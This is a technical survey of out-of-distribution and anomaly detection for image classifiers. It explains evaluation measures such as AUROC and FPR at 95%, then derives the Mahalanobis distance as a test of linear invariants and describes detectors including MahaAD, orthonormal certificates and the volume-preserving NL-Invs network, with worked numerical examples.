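# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs: invariant, subspace and one-class methods compared with density models and other anomaly detectors

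## What a novelty detector is given and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the source of a model's training data. It is needed because a trained model answers any input of the right format, even an unfamiliar one, and often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A detector flags such inputs, so that a hospital can send an unfamiliar scan to a radiologist or a factory can take a scratched part off the line.

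Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and all other inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD. What counts as the same source depends on the purpose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for image classifiers, treats a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that a medical system may reasonably refuse any image that differs from its training images, including a blurred one. Researchers call a change of content, such as a new kind of animal, a semantic shift, and a change in appearance alone a covariate shift.

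The rest of the vocabulary is unsettled. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, use cats to distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, because it is an improbable member of the same distribution. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, because the distribution itself has changed. They then treat the three together, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Yang and colleagues instead distinguish outlier detection, which finds the odd members of a fixed collection without a separate training stage, from OOD detection, which usually accompanies a classifier that must also classify its in-distribution inputs correctly. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution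 Detection*, add that work called anomaly detection typically trains on normal samples alone and looks for perceptual flaws. The same method can therefore appear under several names, and the names are a poor guide to what a given detector does.

### What the detector has to work with

Detectors are better grouped by what their builders may use. A label-free ("unsupervised") detector is built from training inputs alone, such as photographs of undamaged hazelnuts with no notes on what they show. A classifier-based detector can also use class labels, or a network that already tells the classes apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector is a simple example. It takes the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely class, and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input.

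*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) uses simple shapes to show that the same picture can be in-distribution in one setting and OOD in the other. Suppose every training picture shows a pentagon at one fixed angle. A pentagon at a new angle is in-distribution for a shape classifier, because the labels make the angle irrelevant. It is OOD for a label-free detector, because nothing in the training data marks the angle as unimportant. If the training pictures instead show various other shapes, all upright, then an upright pentagon is OOD for the classifier because it belongs to none of the known classes. Without labels, it is in-distribution because it is another upright shape in a varied collection.

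Unlabelled training data may also contain anomalies. For example, a machine might have begun to fail while engineers were still recording its "normal" behaviour. Ruff and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, $(1-\eta)P^{+} + \eta P^{-}$, where $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal data, $P^{-}$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the rate of contamination. Most label-free methods assume that $\eta$ is small, and the larger it is, the more the detector learns to treat anomalies as normal. Some developers deliberately add known outliers, such as stock photographs from the web, to the training data and label them "not normal". How much this helps depends on how closely those outliers resemble the ones the detector must find later.

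### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Most detectors compute an anomaly score $S(x)$, which is higher when the input $x$ looks less like the training data. They flag $x$ if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold.

A developer can set the threshold without any OOD inputs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set one detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out in-distribution data. This keeps false alarms rare but allows more misses. Ruff and colleagues instead accepted more false alarms to reduce misses in 3,772 thyroid records, about 2.5% of them from patients with a disorder. Missing an illness is worse than ordering a needless follow-up test, so they tuned the detector to flag roughly 15% of the records. On the test portion, it caught everyone with the disorder and had a false alarm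 rate of 14.8%.

Comparing two detectors is easier without a choice of threshold. Take ten inputs, six in-distribution and four OOD, which some detector has scored from 1 to 10:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | in | in | in | in | OOD | in | OOD | in | OOD | OOD |

The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area beneath it equals a simple probability:

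$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

the chance that a random OOD input outscores a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The ten inputs make 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The OOD input with score 5 wins four of its comparisons, the one with score 7 wins five, and the remaining two win all six each. That is 21 wins out of 24, an AUROC of 87.5%. Coin-flipping gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

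AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that gives its predictions on random noise a probability of 91% can still serve as a detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the AUROC for digits against that noise was 90%, which means that the classifier gave its prediction a higher probability for a real digit than for a noise image nine times in ten.

In use, however, a detector has one threshold, and a second measure evaluates it at a single demanding setting. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR at 95%) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. Lower is better. In the example, catching three of the four OOD inputs is only 75%, so the threshold must drop to 5 to catch all four. The detector then also flags the in-distribution inputs with scores 6 and 8, so the FPR is two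 in six, or 33%. The measure is sensitive to the hardest OOD inputs. If the OOD input that scored 5 had scored 1.5 instead, AUROC would fall from 87.5% to 75%, while the FPR would rise from 33% to 83%.

Published figures need care because many papers count in-distribution inputs as the "positives". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) did so, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. The threshold must then let 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and the FPR is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. On the ten scores above, all six in-distribution inputs must pass, so the OOD inputs with scores 5 and 7 pass too, and the FPR is 50%, compared with 33% under the other convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC, by contrast, stays the same if one swaps the two classes and reverses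 the sign of the scores.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR of 5% at 95% detection, which would be an excellent result on most image benchmarks. It will raise about 500 false alarms and nine or ten true ones, so about one alarm in fifty is correct. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good in this situation and also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading, because a program that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9% of those inputs.

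### Two test protocols

To compute these measures, researchers need inputs whose source they know. The one-against-the-rest protocol gets them from an ordinary labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The experimenter trains the detector on the 5,000 training images of one class, say aeroplanes, and then runs it on the whole test set, where 1,000 aeroplanes count as in-distribution and 9,000 images from the other classes count as OOD. Nine test inputs in ten are therefore novel, whereas in nearly every practical situation most inputs are in-distribution. The experimenter uses the labels only to sort the images and never gives them to the detector. The experimenter repeats the process for each class and averages the results. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) follows this protocol with ten problems each for CIFAR-10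 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and twenty for the broad categories of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. It runs every problem from ten random starting points.

A similar protocol tests for real defects using MVTec, a collection of industrial photographs covering fifteen kinds of object and material. The detector trains on intact examples of one kind and must then pick out damaged ones, so the novelty may be a small scratch on an otherwise ordinary screw.

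In the dataset-against-dataset protocol, one entire dataset is in-distribution and a different one supplies the OOD inputs. For example, CIFAR-10 can be tested against SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues group the OOD datasets by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, the "near" group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects but of other classes, and the "far" group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline reaches an AUROC of 88.0% on the near group and 90.7% on the far group. With ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, as the in-distribution dataset, the same baseline reaches 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group.

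Datasets can differ in ways unrelated to their content. Zhang and colleagues left out two once-popular OOD sets because the images had obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet that overlapped with the CIFAR classes and were therefore not OOD. Several earlier authors had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later tested on, so Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning.

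CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a standard near-OOD test for classifiers, but Doorenbos and colleagues exclude it from their label-free benchmark. They argue that a detector trained on ten mixed, unlabelled classes has little basis for treating an eleventh as foreign. Their objection is part of a wider dispute over whether the label-free task is well defined.

### Feature vectors and their geometry

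Image detectors that look for differences in content rarely compare raw pixels, because a white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to a black cat. Developers instead pass each image through a neural network, called the backbone, and take the feature vector, which is the list of numbers the network computes at one of its layers. The backbone was usually trained on other data, very often ImageNet, and many detectors use it without further training. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, commonly hundreds or thousands.

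A two-dimensional example shows the geometry. Each training input is a person, described by height and arm span in centimetres. The two are nearly equal in most people, so the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The mean is the centre of the cloud, say (170, 170). The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how far the two vary together. The principal components are the axes of the cloud. The first runs along the diagonal, from small people to large ones, and the second runs across it. In this example, the standard deviation is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

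Now take two new people. One measures (177, 177) and the other (177, 163). Both points lie 9.9 from the mean, and each measurement taken singly is unremarkable. But the step to (177, 177) goes along the cloud, where 9.9 is about one standard deviation, while the step to (177, 163) goes across it, where 9.9 is almost ten. The Mahalanobis distance makes exactly this correction. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, it is

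$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

which amounts to dividing the step along each principal component by the spread in that direction. It comes to about 1 for the person at (177, 177) and about 10 for the person at (177, 163).

Ignoring such differences of scale can make a detector much less effective. In the thyroid example, Ruff and colleagues' detector at first reached an AUROC of only 83.9% on the records they used for tuning, because measurements with a wide range dominated the distances. After they put all six measurements on a common scale, the AUROC was 98.6%.

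The diagonal is a subspace, meaning a flat region (here a line) with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A point's residual is the part of its position that the line does not account for, which is zero at (177, 177) and 9.9 at (177, 163). Real data often lies along curves. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered along two crescents, one large and one small. No straight line follows a crescent, and a point in its hollow can be near the mean of the data but far from every data point. A curved region like this is a manifold, and a subspace is the special case of a flat manifold.

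Detectors define novelty in different ways. Some use regularities in the training data, here "arm span equals height", and treat an input as novel if it breaks one. Doorenbos and colleagues call these regularities invariants. One-class classifiers draw a boundary around the training data and treat anything outside it as novel. Density models treat an input as novel if it has a low probability under the learned distribution. Nearest-neighbour methods store the training examples and measure how far a new input is from the closest of them. Prediction-error methods train a network to predict or reconstruct ordinary inputs and treat a large error as a sign of novelty.

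The person at (177, 163) can count as novel under all five ideas. The ideas can give different results for someone two metres tall with an arm span of two metres, who fits the regularity exactly but is improbable and far from most of the stored examples.

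## Novelty as a broken linear regularity

A detector that treats rare inputs as novel will flag unusual members of the group it should accept. Doorenbos and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of dog photographs that has many German Shepherds and almost no Norwegian Lundehunds. A Lundehund therefore has a low probability under the training distribution, even though it is a dog. Lundehunds are rare in the training set mostly because the breed is rare in the world, which has no bearing on whether a Lundehund is a dog.

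Doorenbos and colleagues propose to describe a dataset by what stays constant across it and to disregard what varies. An input that breaks any of the constants is OOD. For the pictures of a pentagon at one angle, the constants are five sides, one orientation, a white shape and a black background. For the pictures of various upright shapes, the number of sides varies and the other three stay constant. The constants that can be found depend on the features that describe the images. If no feature records orientation, no detector built on those features can detect that the orientation never changes. Doorenbos and colleagues take the features as given, and in practice use a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

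### Invariants, exact and soft

Let $f_1, \dots, f_N$ be the feature vectors of the training inputs. An invariant is a function $g$ that is not constant everywhere but takes the value zero on all of them. Zero is only a convention, since one can subtract any other fixed value. If everyone's arm span equalled their height, then "height minus arm span" would be an invariant of human bodies. To find several invariants $g_1, \dots, g_K$ one after another, Doorenbos and colleagues impose three conditions at every training point:

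$$g_k(f_i) = 0, \qquad \lVert \nabla g_k(f_i) \rVert \neq 0, \qquad \nabla g_k(f_i) \cdot \nabla g_j(f_i) = 0 \ \text{ for } j < k.$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ points in the direction in which $g$ changes fastest, and its length is the rate of change. A non-zero gradient guarantees that $g$ moves away from zero as soon as an input leaves the data in that direction. Without this condition, a function that is flat all around the training data would qualify as an invariant but miss every nearby departure. The third condition makes the gradients orthogonal, so that the same regularity isn't counted twice. For example, "twice the height minus twice the arm span" is excluded because its gradient is parallel to that of the first invariant. A later paper, *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024), relaxes this condition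 and requires only that no gradient be a combination of the others. Under either condition, $K$ invariants in a feature space of $D$ dimensions confine the training data to a surface of $D-K$ dimensions, and any input off that surface is OOD.

Real data is too noisy for this. Most people's arm span differs from their height by a centimetre or more, and a function flexible enough to pass through every training point exactly would probably miss the next person measured. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore look for soft invariants, which stay close to zero on the training data. They minimise the mean squared value

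$$e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g_k(f_i)^2$$

while keeping the gradients orthogonal and fixing their length at 1. The fixed length matters because dividing $g_k$ by a thousand would otherwise make the error a million times smaller without finding any better regularity. The anomaly score of a new input is then

$$s^2(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g_k(f)^2}{e_k}.$$

Each term divides the input's squared violation of one invariant by $e_k$, the average squared violation in the training data. A violation of size 1 adds 100 to the score if $e_k$ is 0.01, but 0.25 if $e_k$ is 4.

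### Why the linear case is the Mahalanobis distance

The problem has an exact solution when the invariants are affine, meaning that $g(f) = a^{\top} f + b$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1. The gradient of such a function is $a$ everywhere, so the condition on the gradient's length holds automatically.

The first step is to find $b$. Setting the derivative of the training error with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = -a^{\top}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors. The invariant becomes $g(f) = a^{\top}(f - \mu)$, which is the position of $f$ along the direction $a$, measured from the mean. Its training error is

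$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(a^{\top}(f_i-\mu)\big)^2 = a^{\top}\Sigma\, a,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This is the variance of the training data along $a$, so the best affine invariant is the direction in which the data varies least.

Minimising $a^{\top}\Sigma a$ over vectors of length 1 leads, by Lagrange multipliers, to the equation $\Sigma a = \lambda a$. Its solutions are the principal components of the data, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The first invariant is therefore the component with the smallest eigenvalue. The second, which must be orthogonal to the first, is the component with the next smallest eigenvalue, and so on up to the largest.

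It follows that $e_k = \lambda_k$. If the score includes all $D$ components, it becomes

$$s^2(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{\big(a_k^{\top}(f-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k} = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu),$$

because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the sum of the matrices $a_k a_k^{\top}/\lambda_k$. The right-hand side is the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose two features have mean zero, with a variance of 4 along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 0.01 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two features are nearly equal in all the training data, so their difference is a tight soft invariant.

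| Point | Distance from the mean | Squared step along (1,1)/√2 | Squared step along (1,−1)/√2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 18 | 0 | 18 / 4 = 4.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 |

The second point is one-sixth as far from the mean but scores eleven times higher. The training data's average score is 2, because each of the two terms averages exactly 1 by construction.

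Machinery gives a practical reason to expect anomalies in the directions where normal data vary little. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) applies the Mahalanobis distance to sensor readings, assuming that the main components capture a plant's ordinary variation. When a pump runs faster and hotter under load, its readings move along such a component. Its distance rises much more steeply if it runs hot at low speed, because that breaks the usual relation between speed and temperature.

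The derivation also shows that the formula differs from the argument about dogs. Doorenbos and colleagues keep all the components and argue that the loose ones have a negligible effect. That is true of a violation of fixed size, but inputs can also move much further along a loose direction. The person two metres tall with an arm span of two metres, for example, scores 0 on a detector whose only invariant is "arm span equals height", but 18 on the full formula, entirely for being unusually large. The Mahalanobis distance thus penalises rarity as well as broken regularities, and a detector that strictly followed the dog argument would have to drop the high-variance components.

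*AP-OOD* (2026) shows that other sets of directions, suitably scaled, add up to the same total score, the Mahalanobis distance. The principal components are the set that solves the minimisation problem, but a high total alone does not identify which regularity the input broke.

### Functions trained to output zero

The idea of learning functions that vanish on the training data predates the term "invariant". *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) starts with a hypothetical classifier trained to output 0 on the training data and 1 on some other dataset. Changing the other dataset changes the classifier, but every such classifier outputs 0 on the training data. Without OOD data, one can still train a collection of functions to output 0 on the training data, and expect some of them to give nonzero outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

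They called these functions orthonormal certificates. Each is a linear function of the features $\phi(x)$ in the last layer of a trained classifier. With the certificates as the columns of a matrix $C$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(C^{\top}\phi(x_i),\, 0\big) + \lambda\, \lVert C^{\top}C - I \rVert,$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance from zero. The second term is a penalty that keeps the certificates close to unit length and at right angles to each other, since they could otherwise all shrink to nothing or all learn the same thing. The anomaly score is $\lVert C^{\top}\phi(x)\rVert^2$. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz noted that with squared error as the loss, the certificates converge on the directions of least variance, the same ones that solve the affine problem above.

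Their score does not divide by the training error, so adding a certificate can reverse the ranking of the points in the two-feature example. With one certificate along the tight direction, (3, 3) scores 0 and (0.5, −0.5) scores 0.5, which is the right order. A second certificate along the loose direction raises the first score to 18 and leaves the other at 0.5, which reverses the order. In general, if there are as many certificates as features and they are exactly orthonormal, the score is the squared length of the feature vector, whatever the training data. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz used as many certificates as features, but their penalty enforces orthonormality only approximately, so training can still shrink the certificates along the directions that vary most.

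They tested the method on four collections of small images, each with ten classes, by training a classifier on five classes and treating the other five as OOD. The certificates reached an AUROC of 83% on CIFAR-10, 92% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 95% on MNIST and 91% on SVHN. Without the orthonormality penalty, the figures were 3 to 5 points lower. The best simple alternative, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the known classes, reached 80%, 86%, 91% and 93% on the same datasets, in the same order.

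These results date from the era of small classifiers and are weaker evidence for low-variance directions than they first appear. A detector based on principal components reached only 55% to 64% in the same test. The link between certificates and components holds only for squared error, but Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz recommended training the certificates with the classifier's own loss. The features also came from a network trained to separate the five known classes, so the method relied on labels.

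### The MahaAD detector

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, arrived at the Mahalanobis distance by different reasoning. They assumed that the features of intact objects follow a Gaussian distribution, so the probability density falls as the distance from the mean grows. Doorenbos and colleagues later named the detector MahaAD (Mahalanobis anomaly detector) and reinterpreted it as a test of affine invariants.

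The detector passes each training image through an unmodified network pretrained on ImageNet. At each of several levels, from early layers that respond to edges and textures to late ones that respond to whole objects, it averages every feature over all positions in the image to get one feature vector. It then computes the mean and covariance matrix of the training vectors at each level. For a new image, it measures the Mahalanobis distance at each level and adds up the distances. Fitting takes a single pass over the training data, which took Doorenbos and colleagues about 90 seconds for all of CIFAR-10.

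The covariance matrix causes a difficulty when images are scarce. The MVTec training sets contain between 60 and 391 images, while one of the levels that Rippel and colleagues used has 272 features. Sixty images vary in at most 59 directions around their mean, so at least 213 directions show no variance at all and the score would require division by zero. The remedy is called shrinkage. It replaces the estimated covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ with

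$$(1-\rho)\,\hat{\Sigma} + \rho\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})}{D}\, I,$$

which moves every eigenvalue a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the average eigenvalue. A standard formula chooses $\rho$ from the data. Even a little shrinkage has a large effect on the tightest invariants. In the two-feature example, $\rho = 1\%$ raises the smaller variance from 0.01 to 0.03, and the score of (0.5, −0.5) drops from 50 to about 17. The score of (3, 3) stays at 4.5.

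Rippel and colleagues compared three distances on MVTec. At the best of nine levels, the ordinary distance from the mean reached an AUROC of 82.9%. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised this to 85.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the relations between features, where a linear invariant such as "arm span equals height" would appear. Summing the Mahalanobis distances from all nine levels gave 94.8% and removed the need to choose a level. MahaAD later had the best average across 73 experiments in which Doorenbos and colleagues compared it with other label-free methods.

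### Which components reveal novelty

If constants identify a dataset, the components of least variance should detect OOD inputs better than the others. Doorenbos and colleagues tested this in four experiments by computing the Mahalanobis score from only some of the components. When they started with the components of highest variance and added more, AUROC rose slowly and levelled off only after the components accounted for over 80% of the variance. When they started with the components of lowest variance, AUROC levelled off after about 3% of the variance.

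Percentages of variance can mislead here, because a few large components often hold most of the variance and the last 3% may be spread over hundreds of directions. Rippel and colleagues had earlier also reported the number of components. At their best level, all 272 components together reached 96.7% on MVTec. The smallest components, which together held 1% of the variance, reached 96.1% alone. The remaining components reached 93.4%, so the large ones were useful too. An average of 15.6 components, holding 0.01% of the variance, reached 89.6%.

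Rippel and colleagues used this to explain why a pretrained backbone helps. A feature that hardly varies among intact screws is difficult to learn from pictures of them. A network trained on ImageNet may already compute that feature because it helps distinguish other things.

The directions useful for detecting foreign images can also differ from those that separate the known classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 features in its last layer. The nine largest components classified the images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512. The other 503 reached 20.5%, when guessing would give 10%. But the 503 small components were better at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the nine large ones and 93.9% for all of them together.

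Recent work on newer backbones gives a more mixed picture than these experiments. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the test from both the high-variance and low-variance ends, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. It measured the spread around each class's centre instead of around a common mean. For one vision transformer, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the low-variance components accounted for most of the detector's success. Some other models came close to their best result with a few high-variance components, and others needed nearly all the components. The useful directions therefore depend on how the backbone was trained as well as on the data.

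Recent evidence from medical images favours the small components. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the features of tumour cells, and studied the residual, which is the part the reconstruction missed. Cell images from an unrelated medical application deviated more than in-distribution images, and the ratio of the two deviations was 1.64 times as large in the residual's low-variance directions as in its high-variance ones. Across three kinds of medical image, a Mahalanobis distance on the residual reached an average AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 81.6% for the residual's length.

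### Noise, small samples and separate clusters

A direction can have a tiny variance because it encodes a real regularity, or because the backbone barely uses it. In the second case, dividing by the variance magnifies noise. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) removed the smallest components, which together held 1% or 5% of the variance, from the features of three large pretrained models. AUROC improved in 22 of 24 comparisons. For one model with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, it rose from 77.4% to 82.5% on the far OOD group. On CIFAR-10, most gains were below one point.

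This is the opposite of what Rippel and colleagues found on MVTec, where removing the last 1% of the variance lowered performance by 3.3 points. Both the backbones and the data differ, and nobody has run the two tests side by side. One plausible explanation is that photographs of intact screws are nearly identical, so the directions in which their features vary least encode what an intact screw looks like. ImageNet's thousand categories have much less in common, and what remains constant across them may have little to do with their content. Estimation error is a less likely cause, because ImageNet has over a million training images for fewer than a thousand features.

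Some directions have no variance. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that the 512 features in a late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier varied in only 85 directions. The other 427 meet the definition of an exact linear invariant. But if no image produces variation in them, they are properties of the network and cannot detect anything. The condition that $g$ must not be constant everywhere does not exclude them, because it applies to the whole feature space, including points that no image can reach.

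Small samples can also create false invariants, because the few training images may happen to agree along a direction that normally varies. New in-distribution images that differ along it then look anomalous. Rippel and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the Gaussian assumption to set a threshold that should have flagged 4.6% of intact objects. It flagged 19.3% with a small backbone and 56.0% with a larger one, even though they had enlarged the training sets with altered copies of the images. The larger backbone had an AUROC of 97.1%, but AUROC does not measure whether the scores of all new images are too high. Using only the small backbone's low-variance components, which detect defects best, raised its false-alarm rate to 29.8%.

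Larger feature vectors make the covariance harder to estimate. Di Salvo and colleagues found that a recent Mahalanobis detector generally became less accurate when they replaced 384-feature backbones with 768-feature versions, probably because the covariance estimate became less reliable.

A Mahalanobis score based on a single mean and covariance can miss anomalies that lie between clusters, however many training samples are available. Suppose the training data forms two round clusters, centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The overall mean is (0, 0), so a point there has a Mahalanobis score of 0, lower than that of any training example, even though it is five standard deviations from the centre of each cluster. Ndiour and colleagues warn that a single subspace for all the data can also miss such structure, and they fit a separate subspace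 to each class where labels are available.

The problem does not always arise in practice. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9% whether they used one common mean or a separate mean for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. House numbers presumably break regularities that all ten classes share, so it matters little which class is nearest. An input that falls between the clusters and keeps every shared regularity would still go undetected.

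The square of the first coordinate stays near 25 in both clusters, so it is nearly invariant, but no affine function can express it. In a similar example from Doorenbos and colleagues' 2024 paper, points scattered around a ring vary widely in every straight direction, but their distance from the centre is almost constant.

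## Learning curved regularities

Suppose the training points lie evenly around a ring of radius 5, centred on the origin. Their variance is 12.5 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis score of a point is its squared distance from the centre divided by 12.5. Every training point scores 2 and the empty centre scores 0, so the centre looks more normal than the data, the same mistake as with the two separate clusters. The function $g(x)=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-5$ avoids this mistake because it is 0 on the ring and −5 at the centre.

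A neural network can approximate such a function, but training it to output zero on the data allows a trivial solution. If every weight and bias in the last layer is zero, the network outputs zero for every input, so it has no training error but can't distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from the data. For affine invariants, fixing the length of the vector $a$ solved this problem. A network's gradient varies with the input, so networks need a different safeguard, and the methods for learning curved regularities differ mostly in which safeguard they use.

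### A network that preserves volume

NL-Invs (non-linear invariants), a 2024 method by Doorenbos and colleagues, passes a feature vector of $D$ numbers through an invertible network that also outputs $D$ numbers. Training pushes the first $K$ outputs, the invariants, towards zero on the training data and leaves the other $D-K$ free to encode whatever varies. The architecture resembles a normalizing flow, an invertible network used in density models, but the training objective involves no probabilities.

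NL-Invs uses a network that preserves volume, so it cannot send all inputs to one point or onto a flat surface, either of which would reduce their volume to zero. A network's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs, and the size of its determinant is the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks small volumes. NL-Invs has two kinds of layer, both with determinant 1, so the whole network also has determinant 1.

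A rotation layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix and adds a bias vector. To keep the matrix orthogonal during training, Doorenbos and colleagues write it as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. For $D$ features, the skew-symmetric matrix has $D(D-1)/2$ free parameters, which is one angle for 2 features and 499,500 parameters for 1,000.

An additive coupling layer splits its input into two parts and shifts one part by an amount that depends on the other:

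$$y_a = x_a + t(x_b), \qquad y_b = x_b.$$

Here $t$ is a small neural network, which need not be invertible. Since $x_b$ passes through unchanged, one can recompute $t(x_b)$ and subtract it to recover $x_a$. The coupling layer's Jacobian is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 whatever $t$ is. The rotations mix the features between coupling layers, so every feature can influence every other. The published network has four pairs of rotation and coupling layers and a final rotation.

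A parabola shows how one coupling layer works. Take seven training points with $x_1 = x_2^2$, where $x_2$ runs from −3 to 3 in whole steps. The two coordinates have zero covariance, so a linear detector finds no relation between them. It gives the point (4, 1), which is off the curve, a score of 0.25, although no training point scores below 1. Now let $t(x_2) = -x_2^2$, which a real network would have to learn, and treat the first output as the invariant:

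| Input | After the layer | First output set to zero | Back through the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3), on the curve | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (9, 3) |
| (1, −1), on the curve | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (4, 1), off the curve | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The layer maps (4, 1) to (3, 1) by subtracting 1² from the first coordinate. Its inverse adds 1² back and recovers (4, 1). Setting the first output to zero before applying the inverse gives (1, 1), the point on the parabola with the same second coordinate.

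The training loss is the sum of two terms that correspond to these steps. With $\hat g$ for the whole network and $P_K$ for the operation that sets the first $K$ outputs to zero, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}} = \lVert \hat g_{1:K}(f)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} = \lVert \hat g^{-1}\big(P_K\,\hat g(f)\big) - f\rVert^2.$$

The forward loss measures how far the invariants are from zero. The backward loss measures how much of the feature vector disappears when the invariants are set to zero. Both losses are 0 for the training points in the table and 9 for (4, 1).

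Doorenbos and colleagues added the backward loss because it made training more stable and detection more accurate. It also guards against a failure that preserving volume does not rule out. The map from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1/100,\ 100x_2)$ has determinant 1, yet it shrinks the first output a hundredfold for every input. A single coupling layer between two rotations can produce this map. The forward loss falls by a factor of 10,000 although the network has found no regularity. The backward loss stays the same because inverting the network undoes the shrinking, so it stays large if the data varies substantially in the shrunken direction.

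### Choosing the number of invariants

The user must choose $K$ before training. If $K$ is too small, the network misses regularities, and if it is too large, the network has to treat ordinary variation as a violation. With $K=2$ on the parabola, for example, all seven training points would have to map to (0, 0), which an invertible network cannot do.

Doorenbos and colleagues set $K$ to the largest number of principal components that together account for less than 5% of the variance. Suppose six components have variances of 12, 5, 2.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The total is 20, so the sum must stay below 1. The three smallest add up to 0.8, and adding the fourth smallest would bring the sum to 3, so $K=3$.

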